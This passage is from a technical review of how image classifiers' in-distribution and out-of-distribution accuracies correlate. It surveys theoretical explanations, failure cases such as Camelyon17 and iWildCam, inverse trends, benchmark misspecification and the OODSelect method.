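An earlier explanation starts from the images' difficulty instead of their geometry. Recht and colleagues supposed that each image has a difficulty t and each model a skill k, and that the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(k − t). If difficulty is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

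Φ((k − m) / √(s² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill on both the old test and the new one. Eliminating k gives a line between the two accuracies:

slope = √(s₁² + 1) / √(s₂² + 1), offset = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₂² + 1)

where 1 marks the old test and 2 the new one. Unlike the Gaussian clouds, this model allows an offset. With s = 1 on both tests, the offset of −0.45 would mean that the new images are 0.64 units harder on average.

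Recht and colleagues presented this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Much of the result follows from assuming that a single number describes each model. Under that assumption, a model with higher ID accuracy must also have higher OOD accuracy, and the normal distributions only determine the shape of the curve. Miller and colleagues add that it is unclear what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images.

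In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) started from the observation that better models tend to get right nearly everything that weaker models get right. They compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs the figure was below 5%. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 80% made their mistakes independently, it would be 12%.

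To see why this helps, suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every image that the previous one gets right. The second model is also right on a further group of images that makes up 10% of the test, and the third adds another group of the same size. If the shift changes the frequency of both groups by similar proportions, the three models stay close to a line. If the shift can change each group's frequency independently, the new accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which don't fall on a line.

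So the argument needs both similar models and a limited shift. Mania and Sra measured how much the frequencies of such groups changed between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They calculated that, for changes of that size, the middle of the three models could be at most 8.4 points off the line through the other two, even if each weaker model was right on up to 5% of images where a stronger one was wrong. In an example where the models made mistakes independently and the shift was the same size, the middle model was 16.3 points off.

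These limits are much looser than the observed fit, in which no model was more than 1 point from the probit line. For CIFAR-10.1 the measured shift was larger, and the basic bound gave a poor guarantee. The analysis also does not explain why models make similar mistakes.

A close probit fit is not strong evidence that normal distributions explain the trend. In Mania and Sra's results on ImageNetV2, two straight segments on ordinary axes fitted almost as well as a probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998.

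Other theorems depend on how the models are trained. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proved an exact linear relation between ID and OOD squared error for a simple network with random, untrained features. In the limit of very large models and datasets, and with vanishing regularisation, the relation holds as the number of features varies, but it fails clearly when the model has too few parameters.

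*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) extended this approach to classification error. It showed that, for linear models with a penalty on squared weights, ID and OOD error rise and fall together as the penalty or the amount of data changes. For some shifts, the relation is close to the probit line. But models trained with different methods can follow different curves, so this result does not explain why nearest neighbours and deep networks fall on the same one.

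### When fitting wrong labels reverses the trend

The correlation can also become negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2025) studies data with a few signal features, which determine the correct label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so a model that ignored them would be unaffected.

Wrong labels in the training data make that unlikely. A model trained until it fits every label, including the wrong ones, can't do so with the signal alone, so it has to put weight on nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on familiar data, but if the shift moves many of the features against them, the small effects add up. With 100 nuisance weights of 0.1 and a shift of 0.5 against each, the model's score for an example falls by 5, which reverses any correct answer with a margin below 5.

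Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on OOD error under three conditions: the model's weights on nuisance features are not too small, the average shift pushes against those weights, and the model's correct answers have limited margins. The bound rises with the number of nuisance features the model uses. They separately showed how fitting noisy labels can make the nuisance weights large. The bound alone does not establish a negative correlation, which also requires ID accuracy to rise as OOD accuracy falls. In their simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

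The second condition explains why this result doesn't contradict Theorem 1. A random shift in the Gaussian model is very unlikely to line up with a classifier's weights, but this result requires it to. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the shift and the weights in a simulation, the correlation was negative for shifts within 45 degrees of directly opposing the weights and became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

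They found the same reversal in images. For handwritten digits with colours that partly predicted the label, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more. They also fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images, with region linked to the label in the training set. With label noise at a probability of 0.5, the correlation was negative among networks that fitted all the training labels. Without label noise it was positive, so the link between region and label was not enough to reverse it. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size kept networks from fitting all the noisy labels.

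## Where does the line fail, and can it be used to choose a model?

Miller and colleagues suggested several uses for the line when a shift has one. A developer who needs a model for new kinds of data could pick the one with the best ID accuracy. A researcher with a new robustness method should claim success only if it puts models above the line formed by ordinarily trained models, and should report both accuracies alongside a scatter plot of comparable models. Anyone trying to narrow the gap between ID and OOD accuracy should probably look at the training data before the architecture, because in the 2021 experiments new architectures mostly moved models along the line, while better pretraining data sometimes lifted them above it.

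A developer who chooses a model by ID accuracy can confirm the line only with labelled data from the new setting, and with enough of that data they could test the candidate models directly. Miller and colleagues answer that a developer who has seen a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts, since CIFAR-10 models fell on a line for four other test sets and satellite models did so across both years and regions. But nobody has defined "similar". Among the corruptions tested on CIFAR-10, fog gives a clean trend but Gaussian noise does not, and many of the same corruptions gave straighter trends on ImageNet.

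### Estimating accuracy without labels

A line can also show which model is best without showing whether it is good enough. For that, the developer needs the slope and offset. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate them from unlabelled data. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracies fell on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and offset. The method therefore has three steps:

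1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of networks on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
2. Fit a line to these agreements on probit axes.
3. Apply its slope and offset to each network's ID accuracy.

Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.4. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.64, so its predicted OOD probit value is 1.08, or 86% accuracy.

Baek and colleagues observed this match only for neural networks, and it isn't guaranteed. If every network has learned to label any animal in a pasture "cow", they will all give the same wrong answer for a camel in a pasture, and agreement will stay high while accuracy falls sharply. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD accuracy without labels, also notes that earlier studies tested such methods inconsistently and on a limited range of real shifts.

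### Tumour images from a new hospital

In the 2021 experiments, the line failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a dataset of small images cut from slides of lymph-node tissue. Models judge whether each image contains breast cancer tissue. The shifted test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and they differ mainly because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

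Miller and colleagues tried several changes to find out why:

| Training | R², single runs | R², average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes to the images | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Stopped at the best ID validation score | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best score on a separate OOD set | – | 0.46 |

Averaging ten runs didn't tighten the standard fit, which suggests that random variation in training wasn't the main cause. The colour changes, which imitate differences between hospitals, helped much more and also raised average OOD accuracy. This suggests the networks differed in how much they relied on stain colour. However, all the models trained with the colour changes had fairly high ID accuracy, so weaker ones might not follow the same trend.

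The test set may also be part of the problem. Its images come from only ten slides, and images from the same slide resemble each other. To test whether this could matter, Miller et al. built test sets of 10,000 aeroplane and cat pictures by making altered copies of a limited number of originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or 500, where R² reached 0.94. Repetition in the training data did much less harm, and R² was 0.89 with only two originals per class. So a test set with many thousands of images can give as poor a fit as a very small one if its images are too similar, although the simulation doesn't establish that this happened with Camelyon17.

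### When the ID test is too easy

The earlier version of the iWildCam data had a different fault. Some images in its ID test set were near-duplicates of training images, because camera traps take photographs in bursts and the dataset's creators had split each training camera's photographs at random between the two sets. A network could score well on these test images by memorizing the training images.

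On this version, the correlation was far weaker. The fine-tuned models formed an almost vertical band, with similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores. The later version, which gave the lines described earlier, splits the photographs by date, which removes most of the overlap. Some training settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues were confident that the split was the main cause. Both versions used unseen cameras for the OOD test, so a missing line may be due to a poor measure of ID accuracy rather than an unusual shift.

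### Same ID accuracy, different OOD accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues had used the term "underspecification" for vertical bands. Their results seem to contradict the linear trend, so Miller and colleagues examined the image experiments one by one.

Miller et al. agreed that OOD accuracy varies a lot for some of the artificial image corruptions in ImageNet-C, but found fairly clean trends for others. Accuracy varied more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet but was still predictable overall. They accepted the evidence of variation from a set of eye images but thought the evidence from skin images was weaker, because tests for variation in four groups gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time.

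They concluded that there was no clear contradiction. The two sets of experiments also covered different ranges of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same ID accuracy, whereas most of the plots in "Accuracy on the Line" run from very weak models to very strong ones. A high R² over that wide range is compatible with the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

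A downward trend is worse for a developer than scatter, because the model with the best ID accuracy is then a poor choice. Teney, Oh and colleagues found such trends on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained just the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the original networks, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

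The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues could also make the downward trend disappear by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten original networks together. The points then formed a vertical band. The networks differed in overall OOD accuracy, which hid the trend within each one. Studies that train every model for a fixed time and pool the results could easily miss the trend.

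Discarding models with lower ID accuracy has a similar effect. The Spawrious paper, which introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations, reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But every method it compared had an ID accuracy of 98–99%, so there was hardly any variation in ID accuracy for OOD accuracy to correlate with.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five other datasets. One was waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird in the training data but often doesn't in the test data. Stopping training at the highest ID accuracy on waterbirds meant giving up OOD accuracy. But waterbirds was designed to create this conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how common the conflict is elsewhere, which Teney and colleagues acknowledged is hard to estimate. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also avoidable, because methods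 that use extra knowledge about the task have achieved higher ID and OOD accuracy than any of Teney and colleagues' models.

They criticised the idea that developers can concentrate on ID accuracy alone. But Miller and colleagues had already included a list of frequently asked questions in which they answered "No" both to whether all distribution shifts have linear trends and to whether researchers should work only on ID accuracy. The two papers' real disagreement is over what a developer should assume about an untested shift. The later results, together with the reversal that Sanyal and colleagues produced with noisy labels, make a positive trend a poor default assumption.

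### Do benchmarks with a line test for spurious correlations?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that flawed benchmarks explain the many positive trends. If a shift leaves a spurious correlation intact, models that exploit it will continue to do well. Some researchers had earlier read the trends as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice.

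Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a collection of chest X-rays to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss patients who have not yet been treated. But X-rays from another hospital wouldn't expose the mistake if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes.

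Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), described one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new data or its signal must become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

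A small calculation shows why a slight weakening isn't enough. Suppose a classifier adds up two cues, the shape of an animal and its background. In training, both cues are equally informative and have independent normal noise, and either one alone gives 84.1% accuracy. In the new data, shape is as informative as before, but the background is less so:

| Weight on background (shape = 1) | ID accuracy | OOD, background cue at 80% strength | OOD, cue useless | OOD, cue reversed |
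|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

With the cue at 80% strength, relying on the background raises both ID and OOD accuracy. Models that rely on the background would therefore score higher on a benchmark with this shift, even though the benchmark is meant to detect that reliance. Higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy only when the cue becomes much weaker or reverses.

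The team then audited the main collections of OOD datasets. Most still showed the line, so by this standard they are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered image datasets from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and an analysis of online comments found that spurious correlations are a concern for text too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without a line and not averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide a single dataset where a method fails. They also suggest looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

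A line is evidence that the shift doesn't penalise spurious features, at least across the models tested, but a missing line isn't evidence that it does, because a small test set or near-duplicate images can also remove the trend. A benchmark with a line is "misspecified" only as a test of whether models avoid relying on spurious features. If a hospital's future patients will resemble those in the benchmark, the benchmark is still a sensible guide to which model will be most accurate for them on average.

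### Finding the images that reverse the trend

Averages were the target of a second paper from the same year. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a test set with an upward trend could contain a large group of images with a downward one. Kaplun and colleagues had earlier found such a group for CIFAR-10 models. The new method, OODSelect, searches for one automatically:

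1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Divide the models at random into 60% for the search, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test.
4. Choose how many examples, S, to select, and give each example a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as low as possible.
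6. Measure the correlation on the selected examples using the models held back for the final test.

The quantity to minimise in step 5 is

corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

where both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the selection close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

The table gives results for the held-back models. Pearson R measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones affect it less. For the comparison in the last column, the team selected the same number of examples by taking those that models most often got wrong.

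| Shifted test | Examples selected | R, all examples | R, selected | Rank correlation, selected | R, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 30,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.83 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
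| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For the chest X-rays, a plot in the same paper gives slightly different figures, 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the selection. With 50,000 images selected, R was −0.83.

The negative correlation also appeared in the held-back models, which played no part in the search for it. This partly answers the objection that the team was bound to find a negative correlation because it searched for one. If the selected images had looked unfavourable to good models only by chance, the pattern should have vanished in the held-back models. It also survived, in a weaker form, when the search and the final test used different families of architecture. Random selections of the same size kept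 roughly the correlation of the full set, and selecting the hardest examples seldom produced a strongly negative one. Picking the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't reproduce the effect.

But the team held back only models for the final test. The X-rays were the same ones used in the search, so the results don't establish that new X-rays of the same kind would show the reversal. Checking that would require describing the group and collecting more examples of it, and the descriptions are still vague. A category of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) made up 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real difference but too small to define the group. AI-generated descriptions of the photographs were inconsistent.

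Wrong labels could also contribute. When there are only two possible labels, a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often, which lowers its score. Most of the 55,000 X-rays are unlikely to be mislabeled, but the comparison with the hardest examples doesn't rule out label errors. A strongly negative R also shows only that accuracy falls consistently, and the drop could still be small.

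The rank correlations only partly support the conclusion by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues that outliers did not drive their results. The conclusion is convincing for the X-rays and comments, where both R and the rank correlation are negative. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation of the selected examples is positive, so a few extreme models may explain the negative R. The abstract of the conference version claims only that the positive trend "can be" an artifact of pooling, and the evidence supports that.

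The X-ray result matters for choosing a model even if its cause is uncertain. Suppose a new model is 5 points more accurate on the full set but 2 points less accurate on the selected 77%. It must then be about 28 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick the new model, even though it would be slightly worse for most patients.

The Camelyon17 R values in the table, 0.80 and 0.99, seem inconsistent with the 2021 R² of 0.40, which corresponds to an R of about 0.63. But the two studies probably used different hospitals, since the standard WILDS test hospital has about 85,000 images, fewer than either hospital in the table. The models also differ, as the later study used 944 with many kinds of pretraining. On the full hospital 5 set, the rank correlation was only 0.48, which suggests that the higher R is partly due to a wide spread between weak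 and strong models. A developer choosing among the strong models would get less help from ID accuracy than an R of 0.80 implies.
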